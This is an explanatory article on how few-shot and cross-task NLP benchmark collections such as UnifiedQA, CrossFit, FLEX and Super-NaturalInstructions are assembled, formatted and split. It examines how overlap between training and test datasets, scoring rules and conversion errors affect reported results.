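# Benchmark collections for few-shot and cross-task evaluation: how they are assembled and how dataset overlap affects their results

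## What these collections test and what counts as overlap

A benchmark collection for few-shot and cross-task evaluation is a set of existing language datasets that researchers have converted to one text format so that they can train a single model on some and test it on others. The larger collections hold well over a hundred datasets, covering question answering, sentiment classification, summarisation, paraphrase detection and other tasks. Researchers usually take a good score on the datasets left out of training as evidence that the model can handle new tasks. That inference depends on the test datasets being different from the training data, but public datasets often overlap. Some use the same Wikipedia paragraphs, and some are older datasets with the questions reworded.

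### Training, testing and the few-shot setting

In this field, a dataset is a list of examples, each with an input and the answer its makers consider correct. It normally has a training set that the model learns from, a development (or validation) set that developers use to choose settings, and a test set that they keep aside for the final score. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, for instance, consists of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) uses a version with 6,920 training examples, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing.

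Language models mostly learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict missing or following words in a very large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular task by training it on labelled examples. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, pretrained a model called T5 on about 750 GB of English web text and then fine-tuned it on translation, summarisation, question answering and classification. One model could do all of these tasks because they put every task into a text-to-text format, where both the input and the answer are plain strings. For translation, they gave the model "translate English to German: That is good." and trained it to output "Das ist gut." For classification, the model outputs the label as a word.

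Few-shot evaluation gives the model a handful of labelled examples of the task, and zero-shot evaluation gives it none. The number of examples varies. *CrossFit* (Ye, Lin and Ren, 2021) allows 16 training examples per class for classification tasks and 32 for most other tasks, while *FLEX* (Bragg, Cohan and colleagues, 2021) draws between one and five per class. An episode is one such training set together with its test examples.

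A model can use the handful of solved examples in two ways. CrossFit fine-tunes the model on them, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The alternative, in-context learning, puts the examples in the prompt (the model's input text), followed by the new question. The weights don't change, so the model has to pick up the task from the prompt. Papers use "few-shot" for both procedures, so two few-shot scores on the same dataset may not be comparable.

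### New examples and new tasks

An ordinary test measures whether a model can handle new examples of a task it has trained on. Cross-task collections are supposed to measure whether it can handle tasks it hasn't trained on, which is harder. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) formally distinguish these abilities as instance-level and task-level, or cross-task, generalisation in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*. For example, a model trained on grammar checking would show instance-level generalisation by scoring well on new sentences to check. A model trained on grammar checking and question answering would show task-level generalisation by scoring well on question typing, which means identifying what kind of question is being asked.

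In their notation, the model trains on a set of seen tasks T_seen and is tested on a set of unseen tasks T_unseen, where T_seen ∩ T_unseen = ∅. For an unseen task *t*, the model receives an input *x* and an instruction *I_t* describing the task, and must produce the answer *y* without having trained on any examples of *t*.

Two sets of tasks can have an empty intersection and still contain the same texts. For example, Mishra and colleagues made two different tasks from Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset. One is to write questions about a paragraph, and the other is to answer them. A random division could put one task in each set, so Mishra and colleagues also used a stricter division that keeps all tasks from the same source dataset in the same set.

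Papers use the word "task" in different senses. Ye and colleagues define a task as a training set, a development set and a test set, so in practice each dataset is a task, and a collection of 160 datasets has 160 tasks. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) uses the word for a general ability that a group of datasets tests, and counts 12 tasks across 62 datasets. The first sense is more convenient for describing collections, with "task type" for the broader family, but a claim about "unseen tasks" is much stronger in the second sense.

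### From decaNLP to the instruction collections

McCann and colleagues' Decathlon, or decaNLP, cast ten tasks, including translation, as question answering over a passage. In the same year, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) brought together nine English sentence-understanding tasks in *GLUE*, with a public leaderboard. They wrote none of the datasets from scratch, and nearly every later collection has also reused existing data. T5 followed in 2019 with the general text-to-text format.

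*UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020) applied that format to twenty question-answering datasets with four styles of answer, training on some and testing on others. CrossFit (2021) extended the idea to 160 tasks of many types, with fixed splits into seen and unseen tasks. FLEX, also from 2021, has twenty datasets and separates four kinds of transfer that earlier work had studied one or two at a time.

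Other collections from the same period attach a plain-language description to each task. Mishra and colleagues' Natural Instructions took 61 tasks from the directions that dataset makers had written for crowdworkers. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 datasets for a model called FLAN. Sanh and colleagues trained their model T0 on prompts from P3, a public pool that held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets at publication. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,616 tasks of 76 types. *The Flan Collection* (2023) merged the most popular public collections into one training mixture and tested the result on task types inside the mixture and on outside benchmarks.

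Researchers still use these collections for both training and testing, sometimes in the same experiment. In *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on 15 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions to find out how much training on several tasks at once reduces performance on each. They followed a set-up that Liang and colleagues had used in 2025 for a method called GainLoRA. Their own method scored an average of 2.68 points higher than GainLoRA on ROUGE, which measures how closely generated text matches a reference answer.

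The benchmark was built to test unseen tasks, but each of the 15 tasks here has its own training and evaluation sets, so this score measures performance on new examples of tasks the models had just trained on. All six models had also been instruction-tuned before the experiment, and that training may have included public collections of this kind. Such overlap matters less for a comparison of two methods on the same base model than for a claim about the models' absolute performance.

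### Seven kinds of overlap

Training and test data can have more or less in common. From the narrowest kind of overlap to the widest:

1. Identical example: a question from SQuAD 1.1, a dataset of questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, reappears word for word in its successor SQuAD 2.0.
2. Paraphrase: the training set asks "Was America the first country to have a president?", and the test set asks whether any country had a president before America.
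3. Same source text with another question: the model trains on writing questions about Quoref paragraphs and takes its test on answering questions about them.
4. Same dataset under another name: QNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, pairs SQuAD questions with sentences from their paragraphs and asks whether the sentence contains the answer.
5. Same task type: the model trains on MNLI and takes its test on SNLI, two datasets that both ask whether one sentence follows from another.
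6. Same answer format: the test set wants "yes" or "no", and so did one of the training sets.
7. Exposure in pretraining: the web text includes pages of trivia questions with their answers, and the test asks trivia questions.

The first four can make a score misleading, because the model may succeed by recalling specific material instead of using the skill the score is meant to measure. Super-NaturalInstructions treats a shared source as leakage for this reason and drops every training task that came from the same dataset as a test task.

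Comparing dataset names is a poor way to detect the fourth kind of overlap. Bragg and colleagues built their few-shot model on UnifiedQA and note that none of the supervised datasets behind UnifiedQA are in FLEX. That is correct by name, but UnifiedQA was trained on SQuAD, and FLEX includes QNLI, which is a rearranged version of SQuAD. The overlap is harmless here because QNLI is in FLEX's training portion, not its test portion. If QNLI had been a test task, a check of dataset names would have missed the overlap.

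A score alone often doesn't show whether a given overlap has changed it. Khashabi and colleagues count two altered versions of BoolQ, a yes/no dataset, among their unseen test sets, although BoolQ itself was in the training data. UnifiedQA scored 81.3 and 80.4 on them, above the previous best of 78.4 and 71.1. A version of the model trained on BoolQ alone already reached 79.1 and 78.6, so BoolQ accounts for nearly all of the result. Much of what that version learned seems to have been how to answer yes or no from a passage, rather than answers to near-duplicate questions, because it also scored 91.7 on yes/no questions from MultiRC, a separate dataset. Establishing a strict case of paraphrase would also require showing that the altered questions derive from BoolQ's training questions and not from its evaluation questions.

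Overlap can also lower a score. WNLI, another GLUE task, consists of sentence pairs made from Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Some of its development examples share a sentence with a training example but have a different label, and Wang and colleagues warn in the GLUE paper that a model that memorises the training examples will get these wrong. Its score will then understate how well it resolves pronouns.

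### Overlap matters relative to the claim

The remaining three kinds of overlap may or may not be legitimate, depending on what the score is said to show. A shared answer format is the easiest to see. When Khashabi and colleagues removed BoolQ, their only yes/no dataset, from the training data, UnifiedQA's score on BoolQ fell from 90.2 to 8.3. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would get about half the questions right, so the model was probably giving mostly answers that were neither. The low score is therefore weak evidence about whether the model understood the passages. A shared format is almost necessary for testing reading comprehension, but it would invalidate a test of whether the model can work out an unfamiliar kind of answer by itself.

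Shared task types have a similar effect, and FLEX gives a sense of its size. In what Bragg and colleagues call domain transfer, the model has trained on the same task type with other texts, while in task transfer it has not trained on the task at all. Upstream training on the seen datasets raised their model's zero-shot accuracy from 67.9 to 87.6 per cent in domain transfer, but only from 36.6 to 41.1 per cent in task transfer. The two settings use different test datasets, so the difference between these gains doesn't isolate the effect of a shared task type. Still, reporting the domain transfer gain as evidence of task transfer would badly overstate the model's ability to handle new tasks.

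Sanh and colleagues point out that a web page of trivia questions and answers in the pretraining data is the same kind of labelled data one would collect to train a model to answer questions from memory. They suspect that such material explains a good part of the zero-shot ability of large models. If a model has trained on such pages, its test results can still show that it can answer trivia, provided the test questions weren't on those pages, but not that it can do so without having trained on the task.

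So before asking whether two datasets overlap too much, one has to know what the test is for. The published collections make at least five different claims:

| What the score is said to show | Example | What training and test may share | What has to be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling new examples of a known task | The 15-task experiment of Wang and colleagues | Dataset, task type, format | The examples, including reworded ones |
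| Handling new classes | Class transfer in FLEX | Dataset, task type, format | The classes and their examples |
| Handling a known task in a new domain | Domain transfer in FLEX | Task type, classes, format | The dataset and the kind of text |
| Handling a new dataset in a known format | UnifiedQA | Format, often task type | The dataset under any name, and its source texts |
| Handling a new type of task | FLAN | Format | Every dataset of that type |

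FLAN's rule is the strictest of these. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into twelve clusters by task type, and they count a dataset as unseen only if the model has not trained on anything from the clusters that contain it. This requires training a separate model for each cluster under test. The rule also depends on how the clusters are drawn. Wei and colleagues decided that paraphrase detection was too close to natural language inference (the task of MNLI and SNLI), so they removed each from training when testing the other. Sanh and colleagues held out sentence completion partly because it might be too similar to inference, and they call the sorting of language tasks "fuzzy". Ye and colleagues described their own grouping, by format and goal, as "flawed" because, in their experiments, training on classification tasks helped with new classification tasks no more than training on non-classification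 tasks did. Readers therefore need to see how tasks were grouped to judge a claim about new task types.

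## Choosing datasets and converting them to one format

### Selecting the datasets

Builders of a collection usually start with the datasets that are easiest to download. Ye and colleagues built CrossFit from Hugging Face Datasets, a library that loads public datasets through a single programming interface and offered 626 of them on 25 February 2021. They reviewed these one by one and ended up with 160 tasks. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one library entry can contain several tasks. GLUE, for instance, is a single entry, but CrossFit treats its grammar, sentiment and inference datasets as separate tasks.

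Ye and colleagues had four main grounds for leaving a dataset out, and each narrows what a good score on CrossFit can show:

| Left out | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets not in English | A choice of focus | No translation, and no evidence about other languages |
| Tasks that need retrieval (searching a body of text for the relevant passage) | They need a separate search component | No test of finding information: the model gets the passage or answers from memory |
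| Sequence labelling, such as marking every name in a sentence | Results depend on how software splits the text, and string outputs are hard to score | Little evidence about word-by-word analysis |
| Very long documents, such as scientific papers | Most pretrained models of the time couldn't process them | No test of reading across many pages |

Apart from the language rule, these exclusions remove tasks that a 2021 text-to-text model couldn't do alone or that its builders couldn't easily score. The 160 tasks were therefore selected to suit such a model, and an average over them doesn't represent language tasks in general. The length rule is also outdated, since current models can read much longer inputs.

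In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh and colleagues applied similar filters for T0. They excluded non-English data, including programming languages and parse trees, and datasets that require knowledge of a specialist field such as biomedicine. We therefore can't tell from T0's results whether the same training would help with medical text.

Super-NaturalInstructions is broader because Wang and colleagues issued a public call for tasks instead of working from a fixed list. They also encouraged students to contribute as part of a course. Eighty-eight people contributed, and 576 of the 1,616 tasks are in languages other than English. Some tasks come from public datasets, and some are simple puzzles, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Others are intermediate steps in making a dataset, such as paraphrasing a question or rating its quality.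 Intermediate steps are an easy way to add tasks, but they reuse texts from the dataset they came from, so the number of tasks can grow much faster than the amount of new material.

Collections also reuse datasets from earlier ones. Sanh and colleagues drew their datasets from earlier papers, including CrossFit. For *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained models to learn from examples in the prompt, and took all 142 of their tasks from CrossFit and UnifiedQA. Because these collections share many datasets, a training method's success on several of them is weaker evidence than it seems.

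Licences also affect what a collection contains. Ye and colleagues don't distribute CrossFit's datasets, but their repository has scripts that download and convert each one. Users are responsible, according to a disclaimer, for checking that the licence permits their use. Dataset owners can ask for their data to be removed from the collection. Downloads can also fail, for example when a dataset hosted on Google Drive has used up its daily quota. A team that isn't permitted to use some of the datasets, or can't download them, will average its scores over fewer tasks than the published results do.

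A limit on input length can change a dataset even if the dataset stays in the collection. Khashabi and colleagues limited UnifiedQA's inputs to 512 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), but inputs from NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, average 607. If the software cuts off the end of an article to fit the limit, it may remove the answer. Sanh and colleagues handled HotpotQA's long inputs by removing the passages that normally come with the questions, so the model had to answer from memory instead of by reading.

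### How UnifiedQA converts a question

UnifiedQA covers four question formats. In extractive questions, the answer is a stretch of text from the passage. In abstractive questions, the model has to write the answer in its own words. Multiple-choice questions come with a list of options and sometimes a passage, and yes/no questions usually come with a passage.

Khashabi and colleagues convert all of them as follows:

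1. Write the question first.
2. If there are options, add a separator and then the options, labelled (A), (B) and so on.
3. If there is a passage, add a separator and then the passage.
4. Use the text of the correct answer as the target, which is the string the model learns to produce.

The separator is `\n`, the usual code for a new line. This is how the procedure works for a science question from ARC, which has options but no passage, and for a question from BoolQ, which has a passage but no options:

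| Part | ARC (multiple choice) | BoolQ (yes/no) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What does photosynthesis produce that helps plants grow? | Was America the first country to have a president? |
| Separator | `\n` | `\n` |
| Options | (A) water (B) oxygen (C) protein (D) sugar | None |
| Passage | None | (President) The first usage of the word president to denote the highest official … |
| Target | sugar | no |

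The model reads the parts from top to bottom as one string. The bracketed word "President" is the article's title, and the rest of the passage traces this use of the word to the Commonwealth of England. The target for the ARC question is the word "sugar", not the letter D.

UnifiedQA inputs include no dataset name or format label, so the model has to work out the task from the question and the layout. T5 inputs, by contrast, have a prefix that tells the model which task it is doing. One advantage of leaving out the prefix is that a new dataset can be used without choosing one. If every training dataset had its own prefix, a new dataset would need either a prefix the model had never trained on or one borrowed from another dataset.

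The drawback is that extractive, abstractive and yes/no questions all have the same layout of a question, a separator and a passage. Only the wording of the question indicates whether the answer should be a phrase from the passage or the word "no". A model can learn the difference only if its training data includes both kinds of question.

### Scoring free text against a list of options

Because the model writes out its answer to a multiple-choice question, it may produce something that isn't one of the options. Khashabi and colleagues therefore pick the option that shares the most tokens with its output, and mark that option right or wrong. If the model writes "the sugar", for example, it gets credit for "sugar".

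Choosing the option that shares the most words with a model's answer doesn't always work well. One example, from the story dataset MCTest, asks who Billy was, and the options include "The skinny kid" and "The big kid". If a model wrote "the biggest kid", the two options would tie on a count of shared whole words.

The matching rule also means that a model can score at chance level without having learned the format. Khashabi and colleagues trained a version of the model on BoolQ alone and tested it on other formats. It scored 14.8 on QASC, which has eight options per question (chance is 12.5), and 20.8 on CommonsenseQA, which has five (chance is 20). The same model scored between 0 and 2 on the extractive datasets, which have no list of options to match against. So a score of 20 on a multiple-choice dataset and a score of 1 on an extractive one may reflect the same lack of ability, and an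 average over both formats depends partly on how many multiple-choice datasets it includes.

For yes/no questions, an output counts as correct if it contains the right word and not the wrong one, so "yes it is" is accepted when the answer is "yes". A phrase copied from the passage usually scores zero, even if it would answer the question for a human reader.

### Mixing datasets of different sizes

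The eight training datasets differ greatly in size: SQuAD 2.0 has about 130,000 training examples and MCTest has about 1,400. Khashabi and colleagues therefore draw each example with a probability proportional to 1/|*T*|, where |*T*| is the number of examples in its training set. Every dataset then contributes equally, on average, to a batch (the group of examples the model processes in one training step). If they had pooled the datasets without this weighting, the model would have trained on MCTest very rarely.

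The largest model trained for 100,000 steps with eight examples per batch, or 800,000 examples. If ARC counts as one dataset, each of the eight datasets supplied about 100,000. The model saw each MCTest example about 70 times, but the average SQuAD 2.0 example less than once. Sampling equally from each dataset stops the large ones from dominating, but it also gives the model many chances to memorise the small ones. If a small training set shares examples with a test set, the overlap could affect results more than the training set's size suggests.

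Other builders mixed their data differently. Sanh and colleagues sampled each dataset in proportion to its size, with a cap for datasets of more than 500,000 examples. Wang and colleagues kept at most 6,500 examples per task. Two models trained on the same list of datasets may therefore have had quite different training data.

### Whether training on other formats helps

Before building UnifiedQA, Khashabi and colleagues ran a pilot study to find out whether a model benefits from training on a format other than the one it is tested on. They trained a small version of T5 on one dataset, then trained it again with a dataset of a different format added.

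One of the test sets in the yes/no part of the pilot was NP-BoolQ, an altered version of BoolQ. A model trained on BoolQ alone scored 51.3 on it, not much better than guessing. Adding SQuAD 2.0, an extractive dataset, to the training data raised the score to 59.4. With about 3,000 test questions, a gain of eight points is too large to be sampling noise. SQuAD 2.0 has no yes/no questions, so the gain must come from something other than practice with the answer format. It could come from practice in reading a passage closely, but SQuAD and BoolQ both use Wikipedia, so some of it could come from familiarity with that kind of text.

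The same addition lowered the score on MultiRC, another yes/no test, from 64.1 to 56.8. MultiRC has only 312 questions, so the drop is about 23 answers and the true effect is uncertain. The drop still matters for reading the pilot's main table, which reports the best added dataset separately for each test. SQuAD 2.0 was best for NP-BoolQ, the science question set OpenBookQA was best for MultiRC, and NarrativeQA was best for BoolQ-CS, a second altered version of BoolQ. The average of these best scores over the four yes/no tests is 5.0 points higher than with BoolQ alone. The best single addition, NarrativeQA, raised the average by only 2.3 points, from 61.3 to 63.6, and adding SQuAD 1.1 lowered it to 60.6.

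The benefit also varied by format. Adding SQuAD 1.1 to the exam dataset RACE raised the average over seven multiple-choice tests from 35.8 to 39.5. Adding SQuAD 2.0 to NarrativeQA raised the average on that part of the pilot from 22.2 to 29.3. Adding another format to SQuAD 1.1 raised the average only from 47.4 to 47.6 at best.

These gains may be smaller for larger models. At the largest size, 11 billion parameters, the model trained only on BoolQ came within about two points of UnifiedQA on NP-BoolQ.

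Khashabi and colleagues used the pilot to choose UnifiedQA's eight training datasets. The pilot's tests included all twelve test sets that they later presented as unseen. Although the model never trained on those twelve, scores on them influenced the choice of training data, so the later results may be slightly too favourable. The effect is probably minor, because they chose only eight datasets and the pilot used a much smaller model. A builder can avoid it by making such choices on a separate group of development tasks.

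### Leaving out one dataset at a time

After training the full model, Khashabi and colleagues measured what each dataset contributed by removing one at a time and training again:

| Removed from training | Score on the removed dataset, before | After | Change in average over all nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 90.2 | 8.3 | −8.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 89.6 | 47.3 | −4.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.0 | 77.8 | −1.3 |
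| NarrativeQA | 65.2 | 52.5 | −1.2 |
| RACE | 87.3 | 78.5 | −1.2 |
| MCTest | 95.0 | 95.6 | −0.2 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 93.4 | 92.6 | +0.1 |

Removing BoolQ from the mixture lowered the average score, but nearly all of the drop came from BoolQ's own score, which fell sharply because the model no longer had any training examples with yes/no answers. None of the other eight scores changed by more than one point, so the lower average is weak evidence that BoolQ is the most valuable dataset in the mixture.

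SQuAD 2.0 is a similar case. Unlike SQuAD 1.1, it includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, and the model is supposed to say so. A model that hasn't trained on such questions will tend to answer them anyway. This doesn't hurt it on SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer, and its score there rose from 93.4 to 95.3.

Removing SQuAD 1.1 made almost no difference, which Khashabi and colleagues attributed to SQuAD 2.0 covering most of the same material. A small change after removing one dataset can thus mean either that the dataset is useless or that another dataset contains the same thing. Khashabi and colleagues didn't remove both SQuAD datasets together, which would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

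The model scored 92.6 on SQuAD 1.1, although its training data did not include that dataset. Someone who compared only dataset names could have reported this as a remarkable result on an unseen dataset.

MCTest was redundant in a more legitimate way. The model's score on it didn't fall when it was removed from the training mixture, presumably because the model learned what it needed from the other multiple-choice datasets. From results like these, Khashabi and colleagues concluded that a fairly small mixture that represents every format is enough to train a question-answering model.

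### UnifiedQA-v2

Two years later, *UnifiedQA-v2* (Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi, 2022) tested whether a larger mixture would do better. It kept the encoding and most of the training settings but trained on 20 datasets instead of eight, for 350,000 steps instead of 120,000. Depending on model size, the average score rose by 0.6 to 2.7 points on datasets that both versions had trained on, and by 1.7 to 4.5 points on datasets that neither had.

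For the largest model, the average on datasets new to both versions rose from 70.6 to 73.7, but more than half of the total gain came from two of them. ReCoRD went from 49.6 to 76.1 and CosmosQA from 67.6 to 81.5. The median gain was about one point. The experiment doesn't show which of the twelve added datasets were responsible, or how much of the gain came from their similarity to particular tests.

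The second version of UnifiedQA was trained on eight of the twelve test sets that had counted as unseen for the first, including NewsQA, Quoref and NP-BoolQ. The researchers therefore needed a new list of test sets. They kept BoolQ-CS on it, although the model now trained on both BoolQ and NP-BoolQ. Anyone who builds on one of these models needs to know which version it is, because a fair test for the first may be part of the training data for the second.

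The paper ends by saying it is unclear whether the gains come from real progress in understanding language or from memorising common questions. More training data makes both explanations more likely, so higher scores can't show which is correct without a check for overlap.

### Several prompts for each dataset

UnifiedQA encodes each question in only one form. Sanh and colleagues object that models trained this way typically don't generalise to other wordings, or to tasks that the fixed format can't express. They instead used several differently worded prompts for each dataset.

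Bach, Sanh and colleagues (2022), in *PromptSource*, describe the software behind these prompts. A contributor writes a template with placeholders for the parts of an example. For natural language inference, one template is:

`If {{premise}} is true, is it also true that {{hypothesis}}? ||| {{entailed}}`

The software fills in the placeholders from each example in the dataset. The text before the three bars becomes the input, and the text after them becomes the target. Bach and colleagues encouraged contributors to write at least five to ten templates per dataset, and other contributors reviewed each template before it went into the shared pool. The pool that Sanh and colleagues used averaged 11.7 prompts per dataset, from 36 contributors.

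Sanh and colleagues found that training on more prompts per dataset consistently raised the median score on unseen tasks and made the score depend less on the wording of the test prompt. Adding prompts from more datasets usually raised the median too, but didn't consistently reduce the variation between test prompts.

Using several prompts per dataset complicates evaluation, because each prompt produces its own score and reporting only the best one overstates the result. Sanh and colleagues report the median and the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the scores. They compared these with GPT-3 results that used a single prompt per dataset, so the two sets of results differ in the number of prompts as well as the model.

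Small choices in a template can also affect the score. Bach and colleagues found that prompts listing the possible answers tended to work better than prompts that didn't. They also advise against adding words such as "The answer is" to the target, since the model then has to predict the phrasing as well as the answer.

Some templates produce nothing for certain examples, and the software skips those examples, so two prompts for the same dataset may test the model on different questions. *SPT* (2022), an experiment with T0's training data, avoided this by leaving out every template that didn't cover the full test set.

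Other templates change the task. For a question-answering dataset, a template may give the answer and ask for the question. Sanh and colleagues trained on such reversed tasks for variety but didn't report test scores on them, because the scores wouldn't be comparable with earlier work on the same dataset. This matters when checking for overlap because one dataset can appear in training in several forms, including some with the original answer in the input.

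### Written instructions with examples

Super-NaturalInstructions goes further and describes each task with a definition, examples with correct answers, and examples with wrong answers. Each example has a short explanation. The average task has a definition of 57 words, 2.8 correct examples and 2.4 wrong ones. By Wang and colleagues' count, the average PromptSource description has 25 words and the average FLAN instruction has eight.

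They simplified this scheme from the one in Natural Instructions, where definitions averaged 134 words. Mishra and colleagues also included things to avoid and suggestions for correcting the wrong examples in that earlier scheme. Much of this material came from directions that had already enabled crowdworkers to do the tasks, which is some evidence that the directions are complete.

Instructions take much more effort to write than templates. For Super-NaturalInstructions, an automatic check first looked for missing fields, duplicate examples and badly unbalanced labels. One or two other contributors then reviewed the instructions, usually over four to six rounds and several days. Finally, crowdworkers commented on the English tasks. The 576 non-English tasks didn't get this last check because Wang and colleagues couldn't easily find suitable crowdworkers for other languages.

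The examples also affect what the results mean. In the standard set-up, the model gets the definition and two examples with correct answers along with each new question, so its result is a few-shot score even though it did no further training on the task. To compare this score with T0's zero-shot results, one would have to remove the examples or give T0 the same ones.

Tasks that require a model to use software or produce working code need more than a pair of strings. NVIDIA's documentation for building such tasks describes two current formats. In one, each line of a file holds a prompt and whatever the scoring program needs to judge the attempt. In the other, each problem has its own folder with an instruction, an isolated software environment to work in, and tests that score the result. Converting a dataset to either format includes writing or adapting its scoring code, which can introduce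 more mistakes.

### Conversion errors

Some mistakes are almost inevitable in 160 conversion scripts. On 15 April 2022, about a year after releasing CrossFit, Ye and colleagues posted a notice in its repository saying that they had found a formatting problem in the dataset processing and that "several tasks may be affected". They asked users of the earlier version to update their data files.

The notice doesn't include the names of the tasks or the size of the score changes, so a reader of a paper that used CrossFit before that date can't tell from it whether the results are affected. If every experiment had the same fault, a comparison of two methods may still be valid, but a comparison between scores from before and after the correction may not be. Later collections could also have inherited the fault. Min and colleagues, for example, adapted MetaICL's processing code from CrossFit's.

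MetaICL also had a formatting problem. In January 2022, Min and colleagues changed their code to separate the parts of the input with new lines instead of spaces, and removed special markers for the beginning and end of the text. Performance improved by 1 to 4 per cent, with the tasks, training examples and method otherwise unchanged. UnifiedQA-v2 reports the same range for the average gain from adding twelve training datasets. The models and tests differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a gain of this size between two papers could easily come from formatting alone.

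Ye and colleagues provide a script that computes a checksum for each converted file, a short code that changes if the contents change, and compares it with the expected value. They also specify exact versions of the software libraries, since a newer version might load a dataset differently. These measures confirm that a user has the same files as Ye and colleagues, but they can't detect an error in the conversion, because a faulty conversion script will produce the same faulty file on every computer.

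To find such errors, builders have to look at the content. Reading a few converted examples from each dataset will reveal missing passages or misplaced separators. Comparing the number of examples before and after conversion will show whether a template has skipped any. For extractive datasets, a simple search can confirm that the answer still appears in the passage after shortening. It also helps to run the correct answers through the scoring code as if a model had produced them. If they don't get full marks, the conversion or the scoring is faulty and will cause some of the errors counted against models.

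## Dividing tasks into seen and unseen

Once the datasets are in one format, benchmark designers decide which of them the model may train on. This choice determines what a good score can show. Published score tables can look the same whether or not the model has trained on other datasets of the same type, so readers need to check how the datasets were divided.

### CrossFit's rules of access

Dividing the tasks isn't enough, because each task has its own training, development and test examples, and a developer could misuse any of them. Ye and colleagues sort CrossFit's tasks into training, development and test tasks, and set a rule for each kind of example:

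| | Training examples | Development examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Update the model's weights | Update the model's weights | Not available |
| Development tasks | Choose settings for upstream training | Choose settings for upstream training | Choose settings for upstream training |
| Test tasks | Fine-tune the finished model | Choose settings for fine-tuning | Give the final score |

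The test tasks stay hidden until upstream training ends. Until then, a developer can measure how well a candidate model learns the development tasks to choose settings such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), but the weight changes from those trials can't carry over to the final model. The developer then fine-tunes the trained model separately on each test task's few training examples. Khashabi and colleagues' pilot study for UnifiedQA would have broken these rules because it chose training data using the datasets later used to test the model.

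Ye and colleagues use the development examples of the training tasks to update the weights because meta-learning, one of the methods they wanted to compare, needs two sets of examples per task. In meta-learning, a model practises learning quickly by taking a trial step on one set, then making the real update based on its error on the other. To keep the comparison fair, Ye and colleagues let ordinary multi-task training use both sets as well.

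In FLEX, Bragg and colleagues provide no development examples for test episodes because they argue that few-shot learning is meant for situations where more data is costly to collect. They also point out that tuning settings separately for each episode on extra data can greatly inflate scores. Developers instead get separate validation datasets and have to find settings that work for every episode. In CrossFit, by contrast, the development set of a test task is as large as its training set, so a classification result with 16 training examples per class uses 32 labelled examples per class.

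The unseen tasks must also be absent from the base model's pretraining. The original T5's pretraining included labelled tasks, so Ye and colleagues used a later version, T5-v1.1, which was pretrained only on web text.

### CrossFit's eight partitions

Ye and colleagues didn't settle on one division of their 160 tasks. They designed eight main partitions:

| Partition | Training tasks | Development tasks | Test tasks |
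|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 120 of any type | 20 of any type | 20 of any type |
| Classification | 45 classification | 10 classification | 10 classification |
| Half and half | 23 classification, 22 other | The same 10 | The same 10 |
| Non-classification | 45 other | The same 10 | The same 10 |
| Held-out inference | 57 other classification | None | 8 inference |
| Held-out paraphrase | 61 other classification | None | 4 paraphrase detection |
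| Held-out reading comprehension | 42 other question answering | None | 9 reading comprehension |
| Held-out multiple choice | 29 other question answering | None | 22 multiple choice |

The random partition imitates building a general-purpose model from whatever tasks are available. But a random draw tends to put similar datasets on both sides. Ye and colleagues label 15 of the 20 test tasks with a named type, such as sentiment analysis or hate speech detection, that also appears in the training set. The other five are in catch-all categories. A score on this partition therefore mostly measures performance on new datasets of familiar types.

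The next three partitions have the same test tasks and the same number of training tasks, so any difference in their scores must come from which tasks the model trained on. Ye and colleagues found from this comparison that non-classification tasks helped with classification as much as classification tasks did.

Each of the last four partitions holds out one task type from a broader family. A model tested on inference, for example, has still trained on 57 classification tasks, which also require choosing a label for a piece of text. These partitions have no development tasks, so a developer has to take the settings for upstream training from elsewhere or set aside some of the training tasks to choose them.

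Ye and colleagues added a ninth partition for a side experiment, which trains on all classification tasks outside GLUE and tests on the GLUE tasks. Because this partition holds out a benchmark instead of a task type, the model trains on several inference datasets from outside GLUE before it is tested on MNLI, which is also an inference dataset.

Some datasets are test tasks in more than one partition, so their results give an idea of how much the division matters. Upstream multi-task training improved the score on RACE-high, a set of multiple-choice questions from high-school exams, by 26.7 per cent in the random partition but only 7.3 per cent when the training tasks included no other multiple-choice datasets. For ARC, the science questions, the improvement was larger in the stricter partition, at 6.5 per cent against 1.3 per cent in the random one. These comparisons don't isolate the effect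 of task type, because the random partition has 120 training tasks against 29 and includes RACE's middle-school questions. Ye and colleagues found no consistent pattern in which training tasks helped a given test task.

### FLEX's four kinds of transfer

Bragg and colleagues define what is new in each test more precisely. They distinguish four kinds of transfer and assign datasets to each:

| Kind of transfer | Related training data | Test data |
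|---|---|---|
| Class | Some classes of FewRel, HuffPost, Amazon, 20News and Reuters | Other classes of the same five datasets |
| Domain | SST-2 (sentiment); MNLI, QNLI and RTE (inference) | MR and CR (sentiment); SNLI and SciTail (inference) |
| Task | None of the same type | Subj (subjective or objective), TREC (type of question), CoNLL (type of entity) |
| Pretraining | No upstream training | All twelve test datasets |

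One round of upstream training serves the first three kinds, which reduces the amount of training needed. The training data also includes two paraphrase datasets, MRPC and QQP. In the pretraining setting, the model goes straight to the test episodes. Bragg and colleagues report results with and without upstream training, so readers can see what the training added.

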